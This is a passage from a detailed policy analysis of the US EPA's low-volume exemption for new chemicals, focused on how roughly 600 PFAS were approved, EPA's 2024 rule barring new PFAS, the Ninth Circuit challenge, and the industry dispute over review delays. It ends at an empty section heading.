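The reviewers would have looked for similar chemicals. PFOA had plenty of data but a longer chain, and the closest short-chain relatives might have had almost no data. If the reviewers thought the new substance would behave like PFOA, they would probably have refused the exemption. If they thought its shorter chain made it less likely to build up in the body, they might have judged the hazard moderate. The company could then have promised to keep the substance out of rivers, which would have made the predicted exposure low.

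The conclusion of that review depends heavily on the choice of comparison, though each step is reasonable and the conclusion may be correct. An exposure estimate based on annual volume also does not account for what happens over decades. EPA has said that short-chain PFAS are as persistent as long-chain ones, and Novak and colleagues cite an estimate by DuPont scientists that certain PFAS take 1,200 to 1,700 years to degrade.

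The chemical company Daikin, for example, gave up three PFAS exemptions in September 2022 that had case numbers from 1990, when the limit was 1,000 kg a year. If it had made that much of each substance every year, it would have made 32 tonnes of each by then. The actual amounts are not public.

Some large PFAS molecules can also break down into PFOA or other well-studied PFAS, so a substance that looks harmless in a short test may still add to the PFOA in the environment. Reviewers are supposed to consider these breakdown products, but for a new PFAS with no data on how it breaks down, they would have had to predict them within the same 30 days.

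The reviews also assessed each substance separately, although people may drink water that contains several PFAS. EPA has since proposed a "hazard index" for such mixtures. The index is the sum of each PFAS's concentration divided by the level EPA considers safe, and a total above 1 indicates a possible risk. In 2022 EPA's safe level was 10 parts per trillion (ppt) for GenX, a short-chain replacement for PFOA, and 2,000 ppt for PFBS, another short-chain PFAS. Water with 6 ppt of GenX and 1,000 ppt of PFBS would be within both limits, but its index would be 0.6 plus 0.5, or 1.1. Separate reviews of the two substances could therefore each find an acceptable risk and miss the possible risk from the mixture.

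In April 2021, EPA acknowledged that it was "challenging to conduct an appropriately robust review" of a PFAS in 30 days (EPA 2021). Its statistics page describes exemption reviews in general as "a robust risk assessment process". Both statements can be true if PFAS are unusually hard to assess, but in that case the short review was least reliable for the roughly 600 PFAS that received exemptions.

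Companies may also have had a reason to send their more hazardous chemicals through the exemption. Novak and colleagues quote a 2011 article in which the law firm Keller and Heckman called it "an attractive option for high-toxicity substances". The firm explained that EPA might well regulate the same substance if the company filed a full notice. A single article is weak evidence of what companies did, but it fits EPA's finding that companies sought approval for PFAS through the exemption far more often than through full notices between 2006 and 2016. If companies do tend to send hazardous chemicals through the lighter review, a regulator cannot assume that substances below a threshold are as safe on average as those above it.

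### How much the companies made

If companies made 10,000 kg a year of each of 600 substances, they would produce 6,000 tonnes of exempted PFAS a year. Real production is almost certainly below this legal maximum, because many applicants commit to a smaller amount, some of the exemptions date from when the limit was 1,000 kg, and some holders may have stopped production.

The amount released is even less certain. In 1995, EPA estimated release rates to water ranging from 0.08 percent for average manufacturing to 25 percent for the uses that release the most. At those rates, between 5 and 1,500 of the 6,000 tonnes would reach water each year. EPA also estimated that a plant making 10,000 kg of a chemical would release 300 to 2,000 kg into the air. These estimates are not specific to PFAS, and a company that had promised to prevent releases should release far less.

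Production figures are hard to find. Exemption holders do not report their production each year, and EPA does not publish the volume limits in individual exemptions. The Toxics Release Inventory, the public record of pollution from US factories, does not fill the gap either. The *Letter to EPA on PFAS Reporting Loopholes (2022)* states that only 38 facilities reported making, processing or using a listed PFAS in 2020, and attributes this low number to exemptions from the reporting rules.

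Better data may come from a rule EPA issued in October 2023, which requires companies to report on PFAS they made or imported in any year from 2011 to 2022. The proposed version of the rule covered PFAS with low-volume exemptions (Bergeson & Campbell, *PFAS Reporting Rules*, 2021). In November 2025, however, EPA (2025) proposed to excuse companies from reporting on some activities they probably know little about.

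### Three claims about what entered

People who say that hazardous substances entered through the exemption may mean any of three things:

1. Companies used it for substances that belong to a hazardous class.
2. Particular substances with exemptions are toxic.
3. An exempted substance harmed people or the environment.

EPA's count is enough to confirm the claim about the class, if "hazardous class" means a group with several clearly harmful members. The exact number depends on the definition of PFAS. EPA's list of withdrawn exemptions includes five more substances that are PFAS under the broader definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but not under EPA's.

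### Are the exempted substances toxic?

Many of the long-chain PFAS that received exemptions are probably harmful. They resemble PFOA and PFOS or can break down into them, and studies have linked those two to cancer, weaker immune responses and other harm. EPA was concerned enough to seek the withdrawal of all 82 long-chain exemptions. The harm is still inferred from similar chemicals, because EPA has not published toxicity findings for each of the 82.

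The evidence is weaker for the short-chain PFAS that make up most of the 600. Madiraju, Gartner and Joglekar (2022) argue in *Petition to the United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a second Earthjustice petition, that the whole class is dangerous because scientists have linked every PFAS they have studied to harm. GenX supports their case, since EPA concluded in 2021 that it is associated with many of the same effects as PFOA, including damage to the liver, the immune system and development.

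Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They cite a laboratory study of 23 PFAS and more than 200 cancer-related changes in cells, which linked most of the PFAS to at least one change. If the researchers checked each substance for all 200 changes and 1 percent of the results were false alarms, each substance would show about two links by chance. The finding is a reason for further tests but does little to show whether any one of these PFAS causes cancer in people.

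The usual reply is that PFAS differ too much to be judged as a class. In its 2010 polymer rule, EPA concluded that they may share the toxicity and other properties of PFOA and PFOS, but declined to say that they "categorically" do. The drinking-water levels EPA published in 2022 also vary enormously. The table compares them with the low and high ends of EPA's 1995 estimates for a low-volume chemical in a stream.

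| PFAS | EPA's 2022 level for drinking water | Low stream estimate (500 ppt) | High stream estimate (5.2 million ppt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 0.004 ppt | 125,000 times the level | 1.3 billion times |
| PFOS | 0.02 ppt | 25,000 times | 260 million times |
| GenX | 10 ppt | 50 times | 520,000 times |
| PFBS | 2,000 ppt | A quarter of the level | 2,600 times |

Madiraju and colleagues emphasize the figure of 1.3 billion, which combines the most potent of the four substances with the highest estimate. That figure does not describe any exempted PFAS, and EPA could refuse an application that would lead to such a concentration. But the reply that PFAS differ has limits too. In the table, the level for PFBS is 500,000 times the level for PFOA, and a reviewer with no toxicity data would struggle to say where between them a new PFAS belongs. At the high estimate, even the concentration of PFBS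 would be far above its level.

Outsiders usually can't check the toxicity of a particular exempted PFAS, because they don't know what it is. Madiraju and colleagues found three that EPA approved in 2021, after it had said that it expected to deny such applications:

| Case number | Public name | Time from application to approval |
|---|---|---|
| L-21-0146 | Polyfluorinated heterocyclic compounds | 47 days |
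| L-21-0216 | 2-Propenoic acid PFAS class chemical | 110 days |
| L-21-0248 | Alkanoic acid PFAS class chemical | 81 days |

All three reviews took longer than 30 days, so EPA did not rush them. But each name covers many possible molecules, so a toxicologist could not find studies of the substance or design a test for it from the name alone.

### Has an exempted PFAS harmed anyone?

Neither petition documents a case in which a PFAS with a low-volume exemption made people ill or contaminated a particular place. Their strongest example of contamination, in North Carolina, involves a different exemption.

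In 2017, officials from the chemical company Chemours admitted that one of its plants had been discharging GenX into the Cape Fear River for close to 40 years. The lower river supplies drinking water to about 300,000 people. GenX averaged 631 ppt in the local utility's water, 63 times the level EPA set in 2022, and researchers later found a form of it in several residents' urine. The GenX was probably a by-product of another process, and TSCA's rules exempt any quantity of a by-product that a company throws away. When DuPont, the plant's former owner, filed a full notice to make GenX as a product, EPA imposed conditions, but they did not apply to GenX produced as a by-product.

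The case shows how far a short-chain PFAS can spread when nobody reviews or monitors it. It isn't direct evidence about the low-volume exemption, which at least requires a review and limits the quantity.

Two other places come closer, but the evidence from them does not implicate an exempted substance. In Pennsylvania, a residents' group says that Gelest and Heraeus, two manufacturers with plants in Bucks and Montgomery counties, each brought a PFAS to market under the exemption. Blood tests of more than 200 people in the area found PFOS at twice the national average and PFHxS, another PFAS, at more than five times the average. But these people lived near two military bases that had used firefighting foam containing PFAS, and the group does not connect the results to either manufacturer.

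The chemical company Solvay has given up 23 PFAS exemptions since 2021. According to the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, one of the petitioners, Solvay's plant in Gloucester County, New Jersey, released replacement PFAS, and the state could not identify most of them. Without their identities, nobody outside the company and the regulators can tell whether any of them had low-volume exemptions.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the exempted PFAS are harmless. Novak and colleagues point out that EPA's methods for testing water can detect only a few dozen of the thousands of PFAS, so a routine test would probably miss a new one. They also cite studies that found a growing amount of unidentified PFAS in people's blood. Newer PFAS are evidently reaching people, but the exemption is only one of several possible sources.

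### Controls, clean rooms and disposal

Defenders of the exemption can fairly say that permission to make a substance doesn't prove that any of it escaped. EPA said in 2019 that it had based most of the PFAS exemptions it had granted since 2006 on restrictions or controls in the applications. Some uses are also well contained. At a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), one speaker described "extremely low-volume chemistries, used in tightly controlled clean rooms" in advanced manufacturing.

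A few hundred kilograms in a clean room probably pose much less danger than the same amount in a spray for carpets. EPA has not published how many of the 600 fall into each category, so the argument may hold for most of them or only a few. The argument is also weaker for waste, because factories eventually have to dispose of leftover chemicals, and Madiraju and colleagues cite research that the most common disposal methods neither destroy PFAS nor contain them safely. By 2020, EPA had acknowledged that it lacked a standard, validated way to measure the PFAS that incinerators release.

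### Exempted substances outside the PFAS class

The 600 PFAS are the only large group of exempted chemicals that anyone has publicly counted and challenged as hazardous. Both petitions cover only PFAS, and no substance outside the class has become a well-known example of the exemption failing. This could be because the hundreds of applications that EPA has refused included the dangerous ones.

It could also mean that nobody has been able to look. PFAS are unusually easy to find in a list of exemptions because most of their public names contain "fluor". No similar term in a chemical's name identifies it as a solvent that damages nerves or a dye that causes cancer.

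## 2021 to 2025: EPA bars new PFAS and tries to withdraw old exemptions

On April 27, 2021, EPA announced that PFAS were "unlikely to be eligible" for low-volume exemptions. It would still review each notice individually, but it generally expected to deny both pending and future ones. EPA did not change its rules and relied on two existing grounds for refusal, that the substance may cause serious harm or that a question about it would take more than 30 days to answer. Companies could still file a full premanufacture notice (PMN).

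Earthjustice filed its first petition on the same day, asking EPA to change the rules themselves so that no PFAS could use the low-volume exemption, LoREX, or the exemptions for by-products and polymers.

From 2021 to December 2024, EPA reviewed 8 low-volume notices for PFAS and found all 8 ineligible, because it had identified risks, could not finish the review in 30 days, or both. It judged all 8 substances, or the chemicals they would turn into, to be PBTs, though it noted uncertainties in 5 cases.

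Companies were now filing about 2 such notices a year, down from about 31 a year between 2006 and June 2016, when they filed 328. Some of the decline may have come before 2021, but the announcement probably deterred many more applications than EPA refused. With so few notices, PFAS explain little of the jump in refusals in fiscal year 2022, when EPA denied 119 exemptions for chemicals of all kinds.

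The second Earthjustice petition lists three approvals from 2021 that are hard to reconcile with EPA's count, since two of the substances have "PFAS" in their public names. EPA did not explain the difference, but it may have started counting later in the year or decided that the three substances did not meet its definition.

### Asking companies to give up their exemptions

EPA's announcement left the roughly 600 existing exemptions in force. In July 2021, EPA launched a program that asked companies to withdraw them voluntarily. A company still making its PFAS could file a PMN first and keep the exemption until EPA decided on the PMN. In return for a withdrawal, EPA would name the company on its website as a participant.

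Withdrawal stops a company from making or importing more of the substance under the exemption. The company and its customers can still use and sell what they have in stock, subject to the old restrictions.

Liskow and Ellis, in *Companies are not withdrawing PFAS exemptions on their own; EPA should*, reported that companies had given up less than 3 percent of the exemptions after eleven months. They blamed the design of the program, because a company that kept its exemption faced no penalty. The pace then picked up for a while, as these counts from EPA's list of withdrawals show:

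| Year | Solvay | Daikin | Unnamed companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2022 | 0 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| 2023 | 18 | 1 | 10 | 29 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 to September 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EPA counted 56 withdrawals as of April 1, 2024. Its list now has 58, a little under a tenth of the 600, with the last two dated March 13, 2024. Two companies made 35 of the withdrawals. The other 23 came from companies that had kept their names confidential and so got no public credit, which suggests that recognition was not the main motive. These companies may have stopped making the substances.

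EPA's 2016 request about long-chain PFAS had worked much better, probably because manufacturers were already moving away from long chains and had little to lose. A company that still sold one of the shorter-chain replacements would have to pay for a PMN to keep selling it. EPA later estimated that filing a PMN for a PFAS costs about $61,000 more than filing a low-volume notice. EPA could also respond to the PMN with new restrictions or require tests.

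### The petition to revoke all 600

In October 2022, Madiraju and colleagues asked EPA, on behalf of 16 organizations, to revoke every low-volume and LoREX exemption it had granted for a PFAS. Holders would then have to file a PMN or stop production. EPA says it has never received a LoREX application for a PFAS, so it had no LoREX exemptions to revoke.

The petitioners argued first that EPA has a continuing duty to check whether exempted substances still qualify. EPA's rules allow it to revoke an exemption "at any time". When it created the low-volume exemption in 1985, EPA called revocation the most important safeguard and told worried commenters that it would revoke an exemption if new information showed that a substance did not meet the criteria. It repeated the point in 1995. The petition also cites 2017 and 2021 rulings by a federal appeals court that EPA had to update its standards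 for lead hazards as the science advanced.

Because the petitioners view PFAS as a dangerous class, they argue that EPA must assume unstudied PFAS "may cause" serious effects, which would exclude them from the exemption under EPA's rules. They also argue that uncertain evidence about a particular PFAS counts against the exemption, because TSCA requires a finding that the substance "will not" present an unreasonable risk.

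The petition's strongest support is EPA's 1985 promise, which EPA had used to justify having the exemption. But EPA doesn't have to begin revoking an exemption until it preliminarily determines that the substance fails the test, and the rules set no deadline for checking. The lead cases concerned a different part of TSCA.

The class argument is also incomplete, because the test covers expected conditions of use as well as toxicity. An untested PFAS in a carpet spray may well cause serious effects, but that is harder to argue for one that stays inside sealed equipment in a chip factory, unless it escapes as waste.

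### What the December 2024 rule changed

EPA proposed new rules in May 2023, received 51 comments, and published the final version on December 18, 2024. The rules took effect on January 17, 2025, and made new PFAS ineligible for low-volume and LoREX exemptions. If a company applies anyway, EPA denies the notice on receipt, without reviewing the substance.

A chemical counts as a PFAS under this rule if it contains at least one of three structures. C, F and O stand for carbon, fluorine and oxygen, and each R stands for another part of the molecule.

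| Structure | In words |
|---|---|
| R-(CF2)-CF(R′)R″ | A carbon with two fluorine atoms, next to a carbon with at least one |
| R-CF2OCF2-R′ | Two carbons with two fluorine atoms each, joined through an oxygen atom |
| CF3C(CF3)R′R″ | A carbon attached to two others that have three fluorine atoms each |

In the first structure, both carbons must be "saturated", meaning they have only single bonds. The definition therefore leaves out chemicals whose fluorine is attached only to a benzene-like ring or to carbons that share a double bond. EPA reasoned that these chemicals break down more easily. They can still get an exemption if they pass the usual review.

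The voluntary program defined PFAS using only a version of the first structure, so more than 600 old exemptions may cover substances that EPA would now call PFAS.

EPA also denies a notice for a chemical that is not itself a PFAS if the chemical is likely to break down into one, or if its by-products or expected impurities include one. For example, a dye made at 500 kg a year is ineligible if its fluorinated side chain breaks off in soil and turns into a PFAS, even if the dye contains none of the three structures.

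The rule granted two of the four requests in the first Earthjustice petition. EPA kept the exemption for by-products, which probably covered the GenX in the Cape Fear River. But it began requiring a company that files a notice for a chemical to include what it knows about releases of that chemical from exempt production, for example as a by-product, at the sites involved.

New PFAS can still reach the market through a PMN. EPA promised to work with other federal agencies to speed up reviews of PFAS that those agencies need for their missions or that meet another critical need. It already gave priority to chemicals for semiconductors and some climate technologies, and said it reviewed these in a third of the time it took for other sectors' chemicals.

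The same rule ended automatic approval of all low-volume and LoREX applications when EPA misses its 30-day deadline, so the chemical must now wait for a decision. Congress had ended the equivalent practice for full notices in 2016 but had barely changed the section on exemptions, so EPA chose on its own to do the same for exemptions. The change matters a good deal because EPA was still exceeding the 30 days in 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of developments under the act.

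### Why EPA barred the whole class

EPA called the bar a procedural step based on its experience with reviews, and said that it had made no determination of risk for PFAS as a class or for any single PFAS.

To grant an exemption, EPA must conclude that a substance will not present an unreasonable risk. EPA expects that in most cases it could not conclude this about a PFAS in 30 days, whether or not the substance is harmful, because there is so little data on most PFAS and their chemistry is so complicated. It had been unable to do so for all 8 notices since 2021. Refusing PFAS at the start also spares companies from filing a low-volume notice, having it denied, and then filing a PMN for the same substance.

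But EPA, not Congress, set the 30-day limit, and EPA could have given itself 60 or 90 days for PFAS. Extra time would not have produced the missing toxicity tests, though. EPA's more convincing argument is that under a PMN it can order tests, or restrict a substance until it has the results, and it can do neither under the exemption.

Industry commenters objected that PFAS are too varied to regulate as one category, and that EPA had no scientific or risk-based evidence for doing so. EPA largely agreed with the first point, writing that it should generally assess PFAS one at a time or in groups with similar toxicity, exposure or uses. But it replied that the bar only determines which review a company must go through, and does not assess any PFAS or restrict its use.

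This reply answers the scientific complaint better than the practical one. A company with a harmless PFAS must pay for the longer review, like any other company, before EPA will look at its data. EPA considered the burden small, estimating that the whole rule would cost more than 3 percent of revenue for only 2 of 187 small firms.

EPA gave a similar answer on fluoropolymers, the large molecules used in non-stick coatings. Some commenters called them safe. EPA said scientists still disagree, especially about releases during manufacture and disposal, but it did not need to settle the question. It had included fluoropolymers because they are no easier to review than other PFAS.

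### Why the old exemptions still stand

In the same document, EPA explained why it was not revoking the exemptions it had already granted. This explanation is the closest it has come to publicly answering the 2022 petition. EPA said it might revoke some exemptions in the future, but only case by case. It wrote that many PFAS have well-identified hazards, but that it had not determined that the entire category fails the legal test. It also said it would consider the possible effects on semiconductors, electric vehicles, national defense and other critical uses.

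This is consistent with EPA's view of the bar as procedural. If EPA has made no finding about the danger of PFAS, it has no basis for revoking 600 exemptions at once. But the result is odd. Suppose one company received an exemption for a short-chain PFAS in 2008, and another applied in 2025 to make a nearly identical one. Nobody has tested either substance for long-term toxicity. EPA refuses the second company because it cannot tell whether the substance is safe, while the first keeps its exemption because EPA has not shown that its substance is unsafe.

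The same doubt therefore counts against new PFAS and in favor of old ones. EPA is also in the awkward position of having granted the old exemptions through short reviews that it now considers inadequate for most PFAS. Europe had a similar imbalance before REACH, when companies had to test new chemicals but could keep selling untested old ones. The US imbalance is milder because a company that develops a substitute without PFAS can still apply for an exemption.

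Revoking the exemptions case by case would be a lot of work, which may be part of the reason EPA has not started, although it did not say so. About 550 of them remain. EPA completed 190 exemption reviews of all kinds in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, reassessing the 550 would take nearly three years if EPA reviewed no other exemptions. Many holders would then file PMNs, adding to a backlog of 571 submissions as of June 2026.

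EPA could start with the long-chain exemptions. Up to 40 were left after its 2016 request, though some of those may be among the 58 withdrawn since 2021. For the rest, EPA already has much better evidence than it has for short chains. It could also find out which exemptions are still in use by requesting production records, which holders must provide. Revoking an exemption need not interrupt supplies to a chip factory, because a holder that has acted in good faith can usually keep producing during the full review.

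EPA does not appear to have revoked any PFAS exemptions by December 2026. Liskow and Ellis found no revocations by mid-2022, EPA revoked none with the 2024 rule, and its page on the program, updated in September 2026, mentions only voluntary withdrawals. The page still gives the total as "over 600", so EPA has probably not updated that figure since the program began.

EPA's separate PFAS reporting rule may provide more information about these substances, but EPA has also postponed that rule. Under the schedule it set in April 2026, companies must start reporting by January 31, 2027 at the latest.

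### The narrower bar on PBTs

The 2024 rule bars PFAS from the exemption, but it bars a PBT only if EPA also expects releases to the environment and potentially unreasonable exposures of people or wildlife. People often leave out this condition and summarize the rule as barring both.

EPA can reject a notice for a PFAS on the basis of the chemical's structure. For a possible PBT, reviewers have to decide whether the substance is a PBT and then estimate releases and exposure before they grant or deny the exemption.

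EPA said this was already its practice and that it expected to refuse exemptions for most PBTs. Its main example of a PBT that might qualify was a chemical used in a closed system to make semiconductors or other electronic parts. EPA generally expects to grant the exemption if workers, consumers and the public have no contact with the substance, none of it escapes, and EPA knows enough to be sure that the company can dispose of it properly.

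The same reasoning seems to apply to a PFAS. If almost none of a chemical escapes, its toxicity is less of a concern, and a 30-day review might be enough. Under the rule, though, a company using a PFAS in a sealed system must file a PMN, while a company using another PBT in identical equipment can apply for the exemption. EPA's best defense is that such cases are a minority and that a simple rule saves work on the others. The difficulty of destroying PFAS waste is another reason for caution.

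### The court challenge

The Environmental Defense Fund filed its *Petition for Review* (2025) in a federal appeals court on January 8, 2025, three weeks after EPA published the rule. The United Auto Workers (UAW) and Alaska Community Action on Toxics, an environmental health group, also sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, eventually heard the three cases together.

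According to Bergeson & Campbell, the challengers complained that companies might still get fast approval for some PFAS and other PBTs, and that EPA was withholding information that TSCA entitles the public to see. Bloomberg Law's *Critics Say EPA Chemicals Rule Fails to Protect Workers, Public* (2025) reported that the challengers filed their opening briefs in October 2025.

No company or trade association was among the challengers. The American Chemistry Council (2026), a trade association for chemical manufacturers, filed a brief on EPA's side. Its lawyers came from Keller and Heckman, the firm that had called the exemption "an attractive option for high-toxicity substances" in 2011. Keller and Heckman's *The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Upholds EPA's Process* (2026) explains that the brief supported letting companies request exemptions for certain PBTs.

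On August 26, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for EPA on every point in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* and denied all three petitions. The environmental groups had argued that EPA had to bar every PBT. The judges disagreed because TSCA allows EPA to exempt "any new chemical substance", which includes PBTs, and to decide "upon application", which allows it to consider each case separately.

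The groups also argued that EPA's choice was arbitrary. The judges found that EPA had considered a complete bar and given a sensible reason for rejecting it, namely that some PBTs can be managed safely in closed systems. They added that the rule covers chemicals nobody has developed yet, so it was reasonable not to exclude them all in advance. The UAW lost because its comment on the proposed rule had asked EPA to change the orders it issues after full reviews, which EPA had not proposed to do.

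The judges did not discuss the bar on PFAS. One could use their last argument against the bar, since EPA excluded all future PFAS in advance. But the judges stressed how much discretion TSCA gives EPA, and a court that takes that view would probably accept either approach and be reluctant to order EPA to revoke 600 exemptions. The ruling sets no precedent, so another court could decide both questions differently.

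*No Ban, No Problem*, a note on the decision by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, advises companies to expect EPA to refuse most PBTs. According to the note, a chemical used in a sealed process for making semiconductors may qualify, but one used in consumer furniture probably would not.

### The rule under the present EPA

President Trump took office three days after the rule came into force, and his administration has kept it and defended it in court. In July 2026 the government published its list of planned regulations. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings*, reviewed the TSCA entries, none of which would change the rules for new chemicals or exemptions. The list includes the plan to excuse companies from some of the PFAS reporting.

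Congress could still change the exemption by amending TSCA. EPA's authority to collect fees from companies was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and House and Senate committees drafted bills that would renew it and significantly change other parts of the act. Beveridge & Diamond reported that neither draft had been formally introduced as of mid-2026.

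## The dispute over delay, cost and the strictness of US review

The companies that want Congress to loosen TSCA say that EPA takes too long to review chemicals that pose little danger, and that the delays are driving new products abroad. Delay and cost matter most for small volumes, because the company has few sales over which to spread them. If EPA refused an exemption for the catalyst described earlier, its maker would have to file a full notice (PMN). For a PFAS, EPA estimated that a PMN costs about $61,000 more than a low-volume notice. If the difference were the same for the catalyst, it would add about $150 per kilogram to the 400 kg that the company sells in its first year, compared with about $6 per kilogram for a company selling 10,000 kg. In the EU, the catalyst company could start selling without registering.

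### How late EPA is

EPA (2025) acknowledged that over four years it had built up a backlog of low-volume notices not reviewed within 30 days. In fiscal year 2024, for example, EPA received about 20 exemption requests a month and completed about 16, so the queue grew by roughly 50 that year.

At the end of March 2025, 79 low-volume notices were waiting for review, and EPA set up a team of risk assessors to deal with them. In April and May, the team assessed all 79 and another 27, raising the average from 15 assessments a month to 53. EPA made final decisions on about 63 of the 79 and was waiting for information from the companies on the others.

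The number of low-volume notices under review for more than 30 days fell by just over 23 percent. That is a modest drop for a team that had assessed 106 notices, so either many other notices were also overdue or new ones became overdue in the meantime. EPA did not publish how many were overdue. It said it had used existing resources, which may have slowed its work on full notices.

EPA was still missing the 30-day deadline in 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond. It had 571 submissions pending on June 1 under section 5, the part of TSCA on new chemicals, down from 584 in January. This total includes PMNs, notices of new uses and exemption applications, and there is no separate published figure for low-volume notices. EPA received 434 PMNs and exemption requests in fiscal year 2024, so the queue is more than a year's work.

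Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council told a House hearing in January 2026 that more than 80 percent of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline, and that 60 percent had been pending for more than a year. These figures overstate the typical wait, because slow cases stay in the queue longer and so make up a disproportionate share of it. If EPA received ten notices a month, decided nine of them within a month and took three years over the tenth, 36 of the 45 notices pending at any time would be slow ones. Still, the delays are real, and one company at the hearing had nine PMNs that had been pending since 2020 and 2021.

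### The semiconductor argument

Chip makers say that they need many new chemicals in small amounts and that hardly anyone comes into contact with them. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association told senators in March 2026 that chip factories typically use new chemicals in very low volumes, in closed and automated systems (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). He asked EPA to base its reviews on those conditions and said the industry was not seeking open-ended exemptions.

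Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, said that testing a new chip chemical in the United States can take up to 15 years and cost millions of dollars, while Europe and Asia approve such chemicals in under three months. By the time a company recovers its costs, he said, chip makers have moved on to newer chemicals.

The low volumes and closed systems are good reasons to expect little exposure in the chip factory. But Isaacs also said that the chip makers' suppliers are usually the ones who seek EPA's approval. A supplier makes the chemical in its own plant, where the controls may be different, and EPA has to consider the workers there too, as well as what happens to the waste.

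Cramer's figure of 15 years does not apply to the low-volume exemption, under which EPA can't order tests. Even after a full review, EPA often lets a company sell the chemical while tests are under way. The comparison with Europe also leaves out the toxicity data that companies there must supply starting at 1 tonne a year.

*NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club sued EPA in August 2026 over two chemicals for making semiconductors. Both chemicals had gone through full PMN reviews rather than exemptions. Their case numbers date from fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, so EPA approved them in less than a year.

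EPA's orders allow the companies to manufacture the two chemicals up to set limits. To exceed them, the companies or an industry consortium must submit test results. According to Earthjustice, EPA had identified possible risks that included cancer, neurological harm and sudden death, but said it lacked the information to calculate them. That uncertainty would have required EPA to refuse an exemption, but under a PMN it could approve the chemicals first and get the data later. A chip chemical that is refused an exemption can therefore still reach the market, but the full PMN review is more expensive and does not guarantee that EPA will understand the risks before production starts.

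EPA can also speed up reviews without a change in the law. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the senators that EPA had standardized its reviews of some semiconductor chemicals and still completed some types in under 90 days. Once reviewers understand the hazard of a group of similar chemicals, she said, they don't have to assess it again each time. Richard Engler, testifying for a coalition of companies that want changes to the new-chemicals program, agreed that this approach works well.

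### Why have companies filed fewer notices?

According to Bergeson and colleagues, an industry witness named Carey told the House hearing that EPA received 593 PMNs in 2015, the year before Congress amended TSCA, and 154 in 2025. He called this a 70 percent decline, but the decline is 74 percent by his numbers.

GAO's count in 2009 was even higher than the 2015 figure, at about 700 new chemicals a year, so this decline does not depend on using 2015 as the baseline. GAO's later figures work out to about 310 full notices a year between the 2016 amendments and November 2024, with 192 in fiscal year 2024, so 154 in 2025 is plausible.

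Carey's figures leave out exemption requests, which have fallen less than full notices. EPA received about 40 to 50 percent fewer exemption requests in fiscal year 2024 than it did low-volume notices in a typical year of the early 2010s. Full notices fell by 68 percent between 2015 and fiscal year 2024.

Companies blame EPA's reviews for the decline. Wise White said that 70 percent of her association's members had introduced new chemicals outside the United States because of the delays. Cramer described a company that labels its newest products "non-TSCA" because it develops them for every market except the United States. Engler said that EPA restricts 85 to 90 percent of new chemicals, and that customers may avoid a restricted chemical because of the extra record-keeping and the suggestion that it is dangerous. If he is right, faster reviews alone would not bring all the filings back.

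The timing supports this explanation, since the decline was steepest after 2016, when EPA had to start making a finding on every notice. Europe's low number of new substances under its old testing rules also makes it plausible. The United States now receives about as many full notices a year as Europe did then, although it never required those tests.

But the decline in filings could have other causes. Fees may have deterred some companies, and others may have moved their research abroad to be near new factories or customers. The findings of GAO and EPA's inspector general support the complaint about delay but do not establish why companies stopped filing.

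According to Bergeson and colleagues' summary, Carey also testified that US research spending fell 77 percent over the same period. This is almost certainly a mistake, since national research spending rose. If it were true, the fall in spending could explain the decline in filings even if EPA had played no part.

A better test would compare filings for different types of chemicals. EPA reviewed semiconductor chemicals in about a third of the usual time under President Biden. If delay was the main cause of the decline, filings for those chemicals should have fallen less than filings for others. Data on whether the same companies kept registering new chemicals in Canada or Europe would also help. The witnesses relied instead on overall totals and their own experience. Review probably caused some of the decline, but there is no good estimate of how much.

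The decline could affect safety as well as business. Senator John Curtis said that some aircraft must use an environmentally worse chemical in the cargo hold, although EPA has approved a safer one for the passenger cabin. If slow reviews keep safer substitutes off the market, people remain exposed to the older chemicals. EPA's statistics do not measure how often this happens, because nobody counts the products companies decided not to submit.

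### The case against faster approval

Critics of faster approval worry that EPA will make the same decisions with less care. According to Freedhoff, about 25 percent of EPA's staff left in the year before the Senate hearing, including many of its most experienced leaders. The part of EPA that administers TSCA had about 40 fewer people than at the end of 2024, when it had roughly 360. Beveridge & Diamond report that EPA's budget request for 2027 would cut about 61 more full-time positions related to TSCA.

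EPA's approval rate for exemptions rose to about nine in ten in 2025, when the agency sped up its reviews. The applications may have been easier, or companies may have offered better controls. But EPA finished many assessments quickly and had few toxicity data, so the increase is at least a reason to check some of the decisions. EPA has not published such a check.

Industry and its critics disagree about how much the missing data matter. Engler said that a lack of data is not the main cause of delays. He blamed poor submissions and EPA's errors, limited resources and reading of the law, and said that his coalition did not want "bad decisions faster". Woodruff argued at the House hearing that the House draft would make it harder for EPA to get the data it needs. These positions are partly compatible, because a reviewer may be able to decide quickly by comparing a chemical with similar ones,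 but more data could still show that the decision was wrong.

Another disagreement is over protective equipment. Senator Pete Ricketts complained that EPA does not assume workers wear it, even where workplace rules require them to. Wise White said that EPA ignores companies' data on equipment use and so overstates workers' exposure.

The result depends heavily on whether workers keep the equipment on. Suppose a worker without a respirator would breathe in five times the safe amount of a chemical, and a respirator lets through a tenth of that. If the worker wears it all day, the dose is half the safe amount. If the worker takes it off for a fifth of the shift, the dose rises to 1.4 times the safe amount. EPA might have approved the exemption assuming constant use, and it would not routinely learn of the higher dose, because exemption holders do not have to send it regular exposure reports.

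A wrong approval can also be harder to correct than a late one. If EPA takes a year too long to review a harmless chemical, the company loses a year of sales. But ending production of a persistent chemical that turns out to be toxic does not remove what has already escaped into the environment, and EPA has been slow to revoke exemptions.

Senator Jeff Merkley asked at the hearing whether the exemption could lead to another disaster like PFAS, since nobody yet knows what the other exempted chemicals will do. Freedhoff replied that EPA should grant exemptions only for chemistries it is confident it knows enough about. That principle of review seems right to me, but it doesn't settle how much knowledge is enough.

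### What the House draft would change

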